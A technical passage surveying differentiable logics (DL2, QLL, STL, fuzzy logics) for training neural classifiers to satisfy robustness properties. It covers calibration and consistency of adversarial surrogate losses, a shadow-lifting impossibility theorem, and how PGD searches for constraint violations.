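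Comparisons also mean the same thing before and after softmax, since softmax keeps the scores in order. They can therefore be applied to the raw scores, which helps when the network is confidently wrong. If the true class has a probability of 0.001, the SCR loss is 0.519, close to its maximum, but softmax flattens its slope with respect to the raw score of the true class to only about 0.001. A comparison between raw scores keeps a slope of 1 however large the error is.

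Verification research has routinely used comparisons like these. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) adds a final layer that subtracts every class's score from the score of the class in question, so that robustness depends only on the signs of the results. *Verifying And Interpreting Neural Networks using Finite Automata* (2022) defines robustness as one score exceeding all the others throughout a neighborhood. Casadio and colleagues also used Marabou to check CR, although they didn't train for it.

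The experiments used data augmentation to imitate CR during training. Two perturbed copies of each image were added to the training set, with the perturbations either random or computed by a single-step gradient attack, and the networks were trained with the usual loss. The SCR networks were instead trained with a constraint loss and a PGD search for perturbed inputs. Any difference between the two groups could therefore come from the constraint or from the choice of perturbed inputs. The comparison also can't show how a network trained on CR itself would have behaved.

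### How three systems write it

DL2's query language defines the predicted class by comparing class scores, and Fischer and colleagues state that training constraints are as expressive as queries. They give "the score of class 1 is greater than the score of class 2" as an example of a constraint that their method can express but an earlier one can't. The limitation that Casadio and colleagues attribute to the DL2 framework therefore comes from one way of writing the formula.

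Vehicle's specification of robustness for MNIST also avoids argmax. It defines a network as advising a label if that label's score is higher than every other label's. In Vehicle's tutorial, the user selects a differentiable logic, a set of rules that turns a formula into a loss, when loading the specification for training.

Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL), the logic proposed in the 2026 paper, expresses CR roughly as "for every class c, if c is the true class, then the score of c is at least the score of every class". QLL gives the comparison between classes c and j the value f_j(x) − f_c(x), and the comparison is satisfied if this value is zero or less. Unlike DL2, QLL does not cut the value off at zero, so a satisfied comparison still has a slope.

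| System | Condition for predicting class c | Scores compared | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 queries | f_j(x) < f_c(x) for every j ≠ c | probabilities | not allowed |
| Vehicle | f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every j ≠ c | network outputs | not allowed |
| QLL | f_c(x) ≥ f_j(x) for every j | raw scores | allowed |

The QLL paper trains networks on this formula and reports that a verifier could prove CR around some MNIST test images, which shows that training on CR is possible. Ekaterina Komendantskaya is an author of both this paper and the 2022 one.

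Flinkow and colleagues still define CR with argmax, and they use SR for their MNIST experiment, but the same paper encodes a similar property with comparisons. The property is for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that gives high scores to bad choices. If another aircraft is far away and much slower, the advisory "clear of conflict" must never have the highest of the five scores. They write this as four comparisons, at least one of which must hold: "clear of conflict" scores lower than "weak left", or lower than "weak right", and so on. This is the negation of "'clear of conflict' has the highest score", which has the same form as CR, so a framework that can encode the property can encode CR as well.

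QLL's version of CR turns out to be familiar. QLL combines comparisons with a smooth approximation of their maximum, which has a parameter p that controls how close the approximation is. Applied to CR it gives

(1/p) · log Σ_j exp(p · (f_j(x) − f_c(x)))

where the sum runs over all the classes and f stands for raw scores. For p = 1, this is exactly the cross-entropy loss. As p grows, it approaches the lead of the strongest rival, or zero if no rival is ahead. Cross-entropy at the worst input in the ball, which is what adversarial training minimises, is therefore itself a translation of CR into a loss. This supports the usual view of adversarial training as a way of getting classes right, rather than its association with SR.

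The comparisons also remove the obstacle that Casadio and colleagues saw to using the network's own prediction in place of the label. A program can compute argmax once at the clean image, store the result k, and require f_k(x) ≥ f_j(x) for every other class j. Training then treats k as a constant, like a label from the data set, so the gradient does not have to pass through argmax. This loses no gradient information, because the gradient of argmax is zero wherever it exists.

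### Ties and strict inequality

CR uses "at least" instead of "greater than", so it allows ties. A network that gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1 for every input satisfies every comparison, and its pairwise loss is zero. A program that needs a single class from such a network has to apply an arbitrary rule, such as taking the first. A pairwise loss of zero therefore doesn't guarantee the right class, and only the prediction loss penalizes this solution.

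Fischer and colleagues rewrite the strict inequality "a < b" as "a ≤ b and a ≠ b". The loss for "a ≠ b" is a constant ξ if the two numbers are equal and zero otherwise. Let d be the true class's lead over a rival, f_c(x) − f_j(x). The full loss is then −d when d is negative, ξ when d is zero, and zero when d is positive. A tie now has a positive loss, so the theorem holds for strict inequalities. But the ξ term doesn't help gradient descent, because it changes the loss only at d = 0 and its slope is zero everywhere else. In practice, training on the strict formula is therefore the same as training on the non-strict one.

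*Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2024) presents proofs about several logics, checked with Coq, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. For DL2, the paper proves that a formula with the value "true" is in fact true, provided the formula contains no negation. The paper's language has only "≤" and "=" as comparisons, so "a < b" would have to be written as "not b ≤ a". The proof therefore covers CR with ties allowed but not the strict version.

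Exact ties between scores are rare in an ordinary trained network, but some designs produce them regularly. For example, Casadio and colleagues limited scores to 100, so any two scores that would have exceeded the limit come out equal. The slope there is zero, so a comparison can't separate them. QLL's formula always contains a tie because it compares the true class with itself. This is harmless in QLL, but the QLL paper reports that the formula can't be used unchanged with STL, a logic adapted from the control of physical systems, because STL's rule for "and" doesn't work properly when one of its parts is zero.

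Near-ties are a more common problem than exact ties. Once the true class's score exceeds another class's by even a millionth, DL2's pairwise loss is zero and no longer widens the gap. The next weight update, computed from other images, can easily reverse the order.

The standard remedy is to add a margin. Instead of f_c(x) ≥ f_j(x), we require f_c(x) ≥ f_j(x) + m for some positive m, and the loss becomes max(f_j(x) − f_c(x) + m, 0). When the two scores are tied, this loss equals m, and gradient descent on it pushes f_c(x) above f_j(x). The new constraint can still be written in DL2 without negation.

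A margin adds a parameter, which removes one of CR's advantages, but the resulting constraint is weaker than SCR. If the true class has a probability of at least 0.52, every other class has at most 0.48, so SCR with η = 0.52 implies a lead of at least 0.04. A lead of 0.04 doesn't imply SCR. For example, if the first class is the true one, the output (0.45, 0.30, 0.25) has a lead of 0.15 but violates SCR because 0.45 is below 0.52. Someone who wants CR without ties can therefore train with m = 0.04 on probabilities and avoid penalising outputs like this one. Like δ and η, m has a fixed meaning only for probabilities.

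### When a small loss limits the number of errors

All of these losses are surrogates for the number of errors, which training can't minimise directly. The quantity of interest is the robust error, the share of data points whose ε-ball contains a misclassified input. It equals one minus the CSat of CR.

For some surrogates, a small loss limits the robust error. If the network misclassifies an input, it gives the true class a probability of at most ½, so the cross-entropy is at least log 2, or about 0.69. Each data point where CR fails therefore adds at least 0.69 to the sum of the worst-case losses. If the average worst-case cross-entropy is 0.07, CR can fail at no more than about 10% of the data points.

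The same reasoning applies to SCR, but the limit on robust error depends strongly on η, because an error implies an SCR loss of at least η − ½. For η = 0.52 this minimum is 0.02, so an average worst-case loss of 0.001 still allows a robust error of up to 5%. For η = 0.95 the same average allows only about 0.2%. A lower η is easier to satisfy, but it makes a small remaining loss less informative about robust error. DL2's pairwise loss gives no limit without a margin, because an error can have a loss arbitrarily close to zero. With a margin m, an error has a loss of at least m, so the average loss again limits the robust error.

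These limits partly answer a general objection to losses, that a small positive value has no definite meaning. The QLL paper lists the lack of a proved link between the loss value and the original property among its main limitations. Such a link is easy to find for CR at a single input, where the class is right if QLL's value is below (log 2)/p. But the limits require the true worst case in each ball, and PGD may find only a weaker one. They are also informative only when the average loss is small, which is impossible on ambiguous data.

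### Calibration and consistency

If some images are ambiguous, the lowest possible average loss can be well above zero, and a network that comes close to it may not come close to the lowest possible error. A loss is consistent if, whenever the average loss of a sequence of classifiers approaches its minimum, their error also approaches its minimum. Calibration is the corresponding requirement at a single input. Given the probability of each label at that input, scores with nearly the lowest expected loss must also have nearly the lowest expected error.

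With two classes, let t be the true class's score minus the other class's score, so t is negative when the network is wrong. Many losses depend only on t. Cross-entropy is log(1 + e^(−t)) when t is computed from raw scores. DL2's pairwise loss is max(−t, 0), or max(m − t, 0) with a margin m. All three are convex, meaning that their graphs never bend downwards. Convexity makes a loss easier to minimise, at least for simple models.

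Without an attacker, calibration and consistency are equivalent if the classifier can be any function. *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) proved that a convex loss is calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at t = 0 with a negative slope there. Cross-entropy meets this condition, and so does the loss with a margin. DL2's loss without a margin fails because it has a kink at 0. This is the problem of ties again, in which a network whose scores are always tied has the lowest possible loss but is no better than guessing.

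An attacker makes the question harder, because an error at x̂ now depends on the scores everywhere in the ball. *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (Bao, Scott and Sugiyama, 2020) studies linear classifiers, where the attacker's effect is simple. If the weights have length 1 and the attacker can move the input a distance ε, the attacker can lower t by up to ε. A classifier is then robustly right only if t is greater than ε, so a lead between −ε and ε counts as an error whichever label is correct.

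When an input's two labels are equally likely, any score inside this band has an expected error of 1, because it is wrong for both labels, while any score outside it is right for one label and has an expected error of ½. A convex loss has its lowest expected value at a score of 0, in the middle of the band, where the error is highest. This is because moving away from 0 raises the loss for one label by at least as much as it lowers the loss for the other. Bao and colleagues conclude that no convex loss is calibrated for robust error with linear models. They also show that convex losses can be calibrated under Massart's noise condition, which requires the label probabilities at every input to be at least a fixed distance from 50:50.

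Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) proved in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* that no convex loss is calibrated or consistent for robust error, even with more flexible classifiers. To see why, suppose that all the data consist of one ambiguous image, which is a 7 half of the time and a 9 half of the time. The table gives the average worst-case losses of three classifiers, each described by the probability it gives to 7 within the ε-ball.

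| Probability of 7 in the ball | Cross-entropy | SCR loss (η = 0.52) | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 everywhere | 0.693 | 0.020 | 50% |
| 0.51 in some places, 0.49 in others | 0.713 | 0.030 | 100% |
| 0.75 everywhere | 0.837 | 0.135 | 50% |

The second classifier is the worst possible one. If the label is 7, the attacker moves to a place where the network predicts 9, and if the label is 9, to a place where it predicts 7. Both losses are nevertheless lower for it than for the third classifier, which is right half of the time. Neither loss is consistent, because as the second classifier's two probabilities approach ½, its losses approach their lowest possible values, 0.693 and 0.020, while its robust error stays at 100%.

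The SCR loss is convex as a function of the probability, so a network can achieve a low loss by keeping its probabilities near ½. The loss therefore fails here even though it is not convex as a function of the lead in raw scores. Replacing CR with SCR supplies the missing gradient but does not make the loss consistent.

Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, found exactly which losses avoid this failure. They considered two classes, any classifier function, and continuous losses φ(t) that never increase with t and fall to zero for large t. Such a loss is consistent for every data distribution if and only if, for some lead a,

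½ · (φ(a) + φ(−a)) < φ(0)

The left side is the expected loss of committing to one of two equally likely labels, and it must be lower than the right side, the loss of staying at the tie. A convex loss never satisfies this, because the average of φ(a) and φ(−a) is at least φ(0).

A loss that satisfies the condition is 1 for every negative t, falls in a straight line to 0 at some positive value ρ, and stays there. The loss is 1 for a tie but averages ½ for committing to a class. It is flat wherever the network is wrong, so misclassified inputs give gradient descent no direction. Smooth alternatives exist, such as an S-shaped curve shifted to the right, but their slope shrinks quickly as an error becomes more confident. There is thus some tension between consistency and the strong gradient we gave up argmax to get.

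*Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (Awasthi, Frank and colleagues, 2021) gives a more pessimistic result: without assumptions about the data, no continuous loss is consistent for robust error, even if it is calibrated. This is compatible with Frank and Niles-Weed's result because Awasthi and colleagues restrict the classifier to a given family, such as linear models, while Frank and Niles-Weed allow any function. A real network lies between these cases, since it is flexible but has a fixed size. Awasthi and colleagues also identify conditions on the data under which some losses are consistent for a restricted family.

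How much these failures matter depends on how ambiguous the data are. Suppose the classes lie more than 2ε apart, as they do in the MNIST training set at the usual ε. Then some function has no robust errors, and making its scores more extreme can bring its worst-case cross-entropy arbitrarily close to zero. As the worst-case cross-entropy of a sequence of classifiers approaches zero, their robust error must too, because the loss on each robust error is at least 0.69. Cross-entropy is therefore consistent on such data even though it is convex.

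*Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) gives a more general criterion. Under some conditions on the data distribution, a convex loss is consistent exactly when the classifier with the lowest robust error is unique in a certain sense. The ambiguous image example does not meet this criterion, because always predicting 7 and always predicting 9 are equally good. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) adds bounds on how fast the robust error falls as the surrogate loss approaches its minimum.

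The results of Bao, Meunier and Frank hold for two classes when the loss uses the exact worst input in each ball. They describe what happens as the loss approaches its minimum, but don't show that gradient descent on a network of fixed size will get there.

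## Turning "and", "or" and "not" into a loss

CR joins several conditions with "and" when it is written as comparisons between scores. The "clear of conflict" rule for ACAS Xu joins four conditions with "or", and other properties also need "not". A differentiable logic has one rule for comparisons and one for each connective, so it can turn any such formula into a number by starting with the comparisons and working outwards. The choice of rules affects which comparisons training targets and what we can infer about the formula from the final number.

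### The rules of six logics

DL2 assigns a loss of zero to a comparison that holds. It translates "and" by adding the losses of the parts, and "or" by multiplying them. This works because a sum of non-negative numbers is zero only if every term is zero, while a product is zero if any factor is.

Fuzzy logics, which are much older, give each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1, and training tries to raise this value. The logic built for Signal Temporal Logic (STL) uses the entire number line, with positive values for true formulas. QLL also uses the entire line but reverses the signs so that lower is better, as for a loss. The table follows *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* and *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*. In the table, a and b stand for the values of A and B.

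| Logic | Values | A and B | A or B | not A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 | 0 (true) upwards | a + b | a · b | no rule |
| Gödel | 0 (false) to 1 (true) | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | 1 if a = 0, otherwise 0 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0 to 1 | max(a + b − 1, 0) | min(a + b, 1) | 1 − a |
| Product | 0 to 1 | a · b | a + b − a · b | 1 if a = 0, otherwise 0 |
| STL | positive is true | weighted average | the same, with signs reversed | −a |
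| QLL | negative is true | (1/p) · log(e^(pa) + e^(pb)) | −(1/p) · log(e^(−pa) + e^(−pb)) | −a |

STL's "and" takes any number of parts at once. Let m be the smallest value, which belongs to the worst part, and let dᵢ = (aᵢ − m)/m be the relative distance of part i's value, aᵢ, from m. A parameter ν controls how strongly the worst part dominates.

- If m is positive, the result is Σ aᵢ e^(−νdᵢ) / Σ e^(−νdᵢ).
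- If m is negative, the result is Σ m e^(dᵢ) e^(νdᵢ) / Σ e^(νdᵢ).
- If m is zero, the result is zero.

The first formula is a weighted average of the parts, with the largest weight on the worst part. The second replaces aᵢ with m e^(dᵢ), which is close to aᵢ when aᵢ is close to m. Because m e^(dᵢ) is always negative, parts that hold can't outweigh a part that fails.

Negation is the hardest of the three to translate. In the Gödel and product logics, the standard "not" is a step function, so its gradient, like that of argmax, is zero wherever it is defined. Affeldt and colleagues avoid this in their 2024 paper by using 1 − a for all the fuzzy logics. DL2 can't have a numerical rule for "not", because every formula that holds has a loss of zero, whatever the margin. Fischer and colleagues instead move the negation inwards until it applies only to comparisons. "Not (A and B)" becomes "not A,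 or not B", and "not a ≤ b" becomes "a > b".

DL2 rewrites implications in the same way. Suppose a network's second output must be at most 3 whenever its first is above 5. DL2 rewrites this as "the first is at most 5, or the second is at most 3". If the outputs are 7 and 4, the two comparisons have losses of 2 and 1, so the formula has a loss of 2 · 1 = 2.

### Which part gets the gradient

Suppose a formula joins two comparisons with "and", and both fail, with losses of 0.3 and 0.1. The next table shows the formula's loss and how fast it changes with each comparison's loss. For the fuzzy logics, the losses correspond to truth values of 0.7 and 0.9, and the formula's loss is one minus its truth value. For STL, we reverse the signs.

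| Rule for "and" | Loss | Gradient on the 0.3 part | Gradient on the 0.1 part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum of the losses (Gödel) | 0.300 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum (DL2, Łukasiewicz) | 0.400 | 1 | 1 |
| Product | 0.370 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Log-sum-exp (QLL), p = 10 | 0.313 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| STL, ν = 5 | 0.295 | 1.00 | −0.06 |

With the maximum, only the comparison with the larger loss gets a gradient, until its loss falls to the level of the other's. With the sum, both get the same gradient, however different their losses are. Łukasiewicz's rule caps the sum at 1. If the losses were 0.6 and 0.5, the capped loss would be 1 and neither comparison would get a gradient, although both fail badly.

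QLL's rule lies between the maximum and the sum. Its loss is (1/10) · log(e³ + e¹) ≈ 0.313, and the first comparison's share of the gradient is e³/(e³ + e¹) ≈ 0.88. The two shares always add up to 1. The parameter p, called the hardness, sets how unequal they are, and is 10 here. At p = 1 the shares are 0.55 and 0.45, but the loss rises to 0.90, far above the loss of either comparison. At p = 100 the loss is almost exactly 0.3, and the second comparison's share is about two billionths.

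The negative number in the last row means that lowering the second comparison's loss raises the STL loss. If the second comparison's loss falls from 0.1 to 0.05 while the other stays at 0.3, the STL loss rises from 0.295 to 0.297. This happens because the smaller loss now gets less weight in the average, which moves the result towards the larger one.

For "or", DL2 multiplies the losses, which gives the comparison closer to holding a larger gradient. With losses of 0.3 and 0.1, the gradient is 0.1 on the first and 0.3 on the second. This makes sense because only one of them has to hold. But the product becomes very small when there are several parts. If all four comparisons in the "clear of conflict" rule have a loss of 0.1, the total is 0.0001 and the gradient on each is 0.001. QLL's "or" would give each a gradient of 0.25.

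### Shadow-lifting and an impossibility theorem

Varnai and Dimarogonas designed the STL rule in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (2020). They wanted an "and" in which improving any one part improves the whole, a property they called shadow-lifting. The minimum and maximum lack this property because they depend only on the worst part.

The exact definition of shadow-lifting is weaker than this description. Affeldt and colleagues require the derivative of the whole with respect to each part to be positive only when all the parts have the same non-zero value. STL meets this condition, since each derivative is 1/n when the n parts are equal. The condition doesn't cover unequal parts, so it allows the negative gradient in the table. The QLL paper describes shadow-lifting as a positive derivative at all finite values. QLL's connectives satisfy this stricter version, but STL's "and"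 does not, although the QLL paper lists it as shadow-lifting.

Varnai and Dimarogonas also proved that no operation on two real numbers can have all three of these properties:

- **idempotence**: "A and A" has the same value as A;
- **associativity**: "(A and B) and C" has the same value as "A and (B and C)";
- shadow-lifting.

The proof is short if we use the stricter version, in which the operation strictly increases with each part. Write the operation as ∘, take any two values a and b, and let c = a ∘ b. Then

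a ∘ c = a ∘ (a ∘ b) = (a ∘ a) ∘ b = a ∘ b = c

by associativity and idempotence. Idempotence also gives c ∘ c = c, so a ∘ c = c ∘ c. If a and c were different, one side would have to be larger than the other, so a = c. The same argument from the other side gives b = c. Any two values a and b would therefore have to be equal, which is absurd.

The weaker definition also leads to a contradiction if the operation is differentiable at the point where both parts equal p. Let g(b) = p ∘ b, with the first part fixed at p. The calculation above shows that g(g(b)) = g(b), and idempotence gives g(p) = p. Differentiating the first equation at b = p therefore gives g′(p) · g′(p) = g′(p), and since g′(p) is positive, it must be 1. By the same reasoning, the derivative with respect to the first part is 1. But by idempotence, raising both parts by the same amount raises the whole by that amount, so the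 two derivatives must add up to 1, which contradicts their sum of 2.

Every logic in the table below therefore lacks at least one of the properties. The last column uses the weaker definition.

| Logic | Idempotent | Associative | Shadow-lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | yes | yes | no |
| Łukasiewicz | no | yes | no |
| Product | no | yes | yes |
| DL2 | no | yes | yes |
| STL | yes | no | yes |
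| QLL | no | yes | yes |

When a property is missing, two ways of writing the same requirement can train a network differently. In DL2, stating a condition twice doubles its loss and gradient. In STL, the loss depends on how conditions are grouped. If A has a loss of 0.3, B and C each have a loss of 0.1, and ν is 5, then "(A and B) and C" has a loss of 0.290, while "A and (B and C)" has a loss of 0.295. Both effects change the direction of training but not which networks satisfy the requirement.

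### What the formal proofs corrected

Affeldt and colleagues encoded the Gödel, Łukasiewicz, Yager and product logics, DL2 and STL in a single framework in Coq, now called Rocq. Yager's logic is a family of fuzzy logics that includes Łukasiewicz's. They mainly studied whether the logics are sound. They call a logic sound if every formula whose value is the number for "true" is true, and every formula whose value is the number for "false" is false.

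Łukasiewicz's logic is unsound because it can count a false statement as true. For positive numbers with a > b, the paper gives "a ≤ b" the truth value 1 − (a − b)/(a + b), so "3 ≤ 1" has the value 0.5. Łukasiewicz's "or" adds values, so "3 ≤ 1 or 3 ≤ 1" has the value 1, which counts as true. A network could therefore reach the value 1 on a constraint while violating every part of it. The Gödel and product rules give the same statement 0.5 and 0.75, both correctly below 1.

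The same group had earlier tried to prove by hand that Yager's logic was sound, by analogy with other fuzzy logics, and the formalisation exposed the mistake. For the formalisation, they also had to prove that their fuzzy comparisons always return a value between 0 and 1, which they had previously assumed.

Varnai and Dimarogonas sketched a proof that STL is shadow-lifting, but only for the case where every part holds. They also did not mention that the proof relies on L'Hôpital's rule, a theorem about limits of fractions. Affeldt and colleagues supplied the proof for the case where a part fails, which matters more for training because violated constraints are the ones that training has to repair.

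They also had to decide which values count as true in STL, which had no soundness statement. If only infinity counts as true, soundness holds trivially because no ordinary formula reaches infinity. If zero and all positive values count as true, negation fails. "3 = 3" and "not 3 = 3" both have the value 0, because reversing the sign of zero changes nothing, so both count as true. Removing zero from the scale would damage the differentiability that STL was designed for. They chose the second option and proved soundness for formulas without "not", the same restriction as in their proof for DL2.

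The 2026 journal version, *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, examines which of these logics fit a residuated lattice, the standard algebra for fuzzy logics. In such an algebra, "x and y" is at most as true as z exactly when y is at most as true as "x implies z". DL2 fits if it is given a second pair of connectives, the minimum and maximum. STL fits only in the limit as ν goes to infinity, where its "and" becomes the minimum and is no longer shadow-lifting. The paper also gives formal proof rules for DL2 and this limiting form of STL, and shows that the rules are sound.

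### Quantitative Linear Logic

QLL keeps associativity and shadow-lifting but gives up idempotence. It is based on linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced in the 1980s. In linear logic, a proof can't freely copy or discard a premise. This suits numerical truth values, because counting a premise twice changes a sum.

Linear logic has two versions of "and". One combines independent statements, and QLL translates it as addition. The other combines statements that share the same context, and QLL translates it as log-sum-exp, the formula in the table of rules. People who write specifications normally mean the second version. Capucci and colleagues chose these operations because machine learning already adds independent losses and uses log-sum-exp in cross-entropy. One equation in their paper swaps the formulas for "and" and "or", but their table matches the version given here.

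As p grows, QLL's "and" approaches the maximum and its "or" approaches the minimum, which are the usual connectives when lower values are better. For any p, addition distributes over both, so adding a margin m to every comparison in a conjunction raises the conjunction's value by exactly m.

The cost of giving up idempotence is easy to calculate. If A has the value a, then "A and A" has the value

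(1/p) · log(2e^(pa)) = a + (log 2)/p

The excess is (log n)/p for n copies, or about 0.07 for two copies at p = 10. A larger p makes the excess smaller but concentrates the gradient on the worst part, so no value of p gives both a nearly idempotent "and" and an evenly spread gradient.

### What the adequacy theorem says

In QLL, every proof has a number called its validity. A formula's provability is the highest validity of any of its proofs, whereas in ordinary logic a formula either has a proof or doesn't. Each rule of proof combines the validities of its premises. If A and B have proofs of validity u and v, the rule for "and" gives a proof of validity (u^(−p) + v^(−p))^(−1/p). Capucci and colleagues show that proofs that go through an intermediate statement can't have a higher validity than direct ones. This result, called cut elimination, is a standard test of whether a proof system is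 well designed.

To apply the system to a network, they fix an input x and a labelled data point. They add axioms that give each output of the network a validity of e^(−score) and each label a validity equal to its value. The adequacy theorem then states that, for every formula φ,

e^(−loss of φ) = provability of φ

The two failed comparisons from the earlier example have losses of 0.3 and 0.1, so their provabilities are e^(−0.3) ≈ 0.74 and e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90. With p = 10, the rule for "and" gives about 0.73, which is e^(−0.313), as the theorem requires.

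In CR, the comparison between the true class c and a rival j has the loss f_j(x) − f_c(x) in raw scores, so its provability is e^(f_c(x) − f_j(x)). This equals the true class's softmax probability divided by the rival's. If the network gives the true class a probability of 0.40 and the rival 0.45, the provability of "the true class is at least as high" is 0.40/0.45 ≈ 0.89. Provability is 1 when the classes tie and above 1 when the true class leads.

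The theorem gives every value of the loss a logical meaning, and a lower loss always means higher provability. But the axioms take their values from the network's own scores, so the theorem shows that the loss and the proof system agree, without providing independent evidence about the network.

### From a number back to yes or no

To decide whether a formula holds, Capucci and colleagues count it as satisfied if its provability is above zero. This test is too weak for formulas about a network's scores, because e^(−loss) is positive for any finite loss, however badly the network violates the formula. The useful threshold is a provability of 1, which corresponds to a loss of zero.

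With that threshold, the QLL paper proves that a formula is true exactly when its loss is zero or less, but only in the limit p = ∞, where the connectives are the maximum and minimum. Under its definition of "true", a formula and its negation are both true when the value is exactly zero. This difficulty led Affeldt and colleagues to exclude negation from STL.

Training uses a finite p, and there the result depends on the connectives. QLL's "and" is never below the maximum of its parts, so if its value is zero or less, every part holds. QLL's "or" can be lower than the minimum of its parts. If all four comparisons in the "clear of conflict" rule fail with a loss of 0.1 and p is 10, the value of the whole is

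−(1/10) · log(4e^(−1)) ≈ −0.04

The formula looks satisfied although all four comparisons fail. This error is limited, because the value of an "or" of n parts is at most (log n)/p below the minimum of their values. For four parts and p = 10, that is about 0.14, so a value of −0.14 or less guarantees that at least one comparison holds. In a formula with nested "ors" and negation only in the comparisons, these limits add up.

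DL2's theorem covers only a loss of exactly zero, but under its rules a small positive loss also limits how badly the formula fails. If an "and" of comparisons has a loss of t, no comparison fails by more than t, since none of the terms can be negative. If an "or" of n comparisons has a loss of t, at least one of them fails by no more than the n-th root of t. This bound is weak. With four comparisons, a loss of 0.0001 guarantees only that one of them is within 0.1 of holding. A positive DL2 loss always means that the formula fails, but a loss of zero doesn't show by how much it holds. QLL does show this for a comparison, since a value of −0.2 means that it holds by 0.2.

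All of these guarantees apply to a single input x. Capucci and colleagues restrict their theorem to propositional specifications. In these, "for all" is a long "and" and can range only over a finite set, such as the ten classes of MNIST, so the theorem doesn't extend to the whole ε-ball.

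## Turning "for all nearby inputs" into a training step

All four definitions of robustness make a claim about every x in the ε-ball. The ball contains infinitely many inputs, so a loss can't have one term for each of them, as it can for the ten classes of MNIST. The exact counterpart of "for all" is the largest constraint loss anywhere in the ball. If ℓ(x) is the constraint loss at x, this worst-case loss is

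M = max ℓ(x) over all x with ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε

With a loss like DL2's, M is zero exactly when the constraint holds throughout the ball. Computing M takes too long, so training uses ℓ(x′) instead, where x′ is a single input found by a search.

### Why training doesn't compute the exact worst case

A ReLU unit is off when it outputs 0 and on when it outputs its input unchanged. For a fixed pattern of on and off units, the whole network is linear, and a computer can quickly find the worst input that produces that pattern. Wurm uses this to show that a violation is easy to confirm for anyone who knows the right pattern. Ruling out a violation is much harder because it requires covering every pattern. The networks that Casadio and colleagues trained on 28 × 28 images had a hidden layer of 100 ReLU units, which allows 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10³⁰.

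Most of these patterns can't occur inside a small ball, and verifiers save time by discarding them. But Wurm proves that checking CR, SR or LR is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks and the maximum-coordinate distance, so no known algorithm solves every such problem in time polynomial in the network's size.

Training also has to repeat the search for every image on each pass through the data, because the weights keep changing. Casadio and colleagues' experiments used 60,000 images and 100 passes, which requires six million searches.

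### A lower bound on the worst case

Since x′ lies in the ball, ℓ(x′) can't be larger than M. A positive ℓ(x′) therefore proves that the network violates the constraint, but a value of zero proves only that the constraint holds at x′. Suppose a network gives an image of a 7 a probability of 0.85, and the search finds an x′ where the probability falls to 0.82. With δ = 0.05, the SR loss is zero and the constraint causes no update. If the probability falls to 0.45 at some other input in the ball, M is 0.35.

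More searching can raise the lower bound on M but can't turn it into an upper bound. In their MNIST experiment, Flinkow and colleagues ran 20 PGD steps from each of 30 random starting points, or 600 steps per image, and the result was still a lower bound. Casadio and colleagues point out that random sampling can find a violation where an attack has failed. Certified training instead computes an upper bound on M, and an upper bound of zero proves the property.

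The choice of x′ also affects the direction of the update. If x′ is the only worst input in the ball, the gradient of ℓ(x′) with respect to the weights equals the gradient of M. If x′ isn't the worst input, the update lowers the loss at x′ but may leave M unchanged or raise it. A falling constraint loss can therefore mean that the network is becoming more robust or that the search is getting worse at finding violations.

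### Where the search starts

Casadio and colleagues define PGD as starting at x̂. This works for cross-entropy, which normally has a nonzero gradient there. It fails for SR when the constraint compares f(x) with f(x̂), because the distance between the two outputs is zero at x̂, its smallest possible value. The squared distance has a gradient of zero at that point. The unsquared distance has a kink, like |t| at t = 0, and software usually returns a gradient of zero for it. PGD then stays at x̂, where the loss is zero however fragile the network is.

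LR has the same problem, since both sides of its inequality are zero at x̂, so a search for a violation of SR or LR has to start elsewhere in the ball. The 2021 version of SR, which compares the output with the label, mostly avoids the problem because f(x̂) normally differs from the label.

Starting the search a small step away from x̂ may not be enough, because DL2's loss for SR is zero wherever the output has moved by less than δ. Suppose ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05, and moving the image a distance t in the worst direction lowers the probability of 7 by 2t. At the edge of the ball, the probability has fallen by 0.20, so the loss is 0.15. But the loss is zero up to t = 0.025, so a search that starts closer than this has no slope to follow.

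Random starting points help only if some of them already violate the constraint. In the MNIST network that Flinkow and colleagues trained without constraints, about 14% of random inputs violated it. If this rate were the same for every image, 30 random starts would include at least one violation for 99% of the images. If training reduced the rate to 2%, they would include one for only 45%. A search that follows the cut-off loss therefore gets worse at finding violations as training makes them rarer, and CSec measured with it comes out too high.

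Searching with a function that is not cut off avoids this problem. Affeldt and colleagues show that in STL, SR has the value δ − ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖, which changes with the output difference both below and above δ. Fischer and colleagues search with the loss of the negated constraint, which becomes flat once the original constraint fails, so the search tends to stop soon after the first violation instead of continuing to the worst one. A program can also search with the output difference itself and use the cut-off loss only to update the weights.

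SCR needs only the first part of this remedy. If the clean image x̂ has a probability of 0.85 and η = 0.52, SCR's cut-off loss is also flat at x̂, but the probability itself has a slope there, so the search can start at x̂.

Another weakness of LR is that its loss is least sensitive to violations close to x̂, where LR is stricter than SR. Suppose L = 10, but the output changes 20 times as fast as the input in some direction. The loss is 2 − 1 = 1 at a distance of 0.1 but only 0.01 at a distance of 0.001, although the network exceeds the permitted rate by the same factor at both distances.

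### Regions that a search can use

The framework of Flinkow and colleagues handles properties of the form

for all x, if P(x) then Q(f(x))

P describes the inputs to which the property applies. It can combine conditions of the form lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ with constant bounds, but it can't include the network. Q can be any formula about the outputs that contains no further "for all" or "exists". A differentiable logic translates Q into a loss, while P only limits the search.

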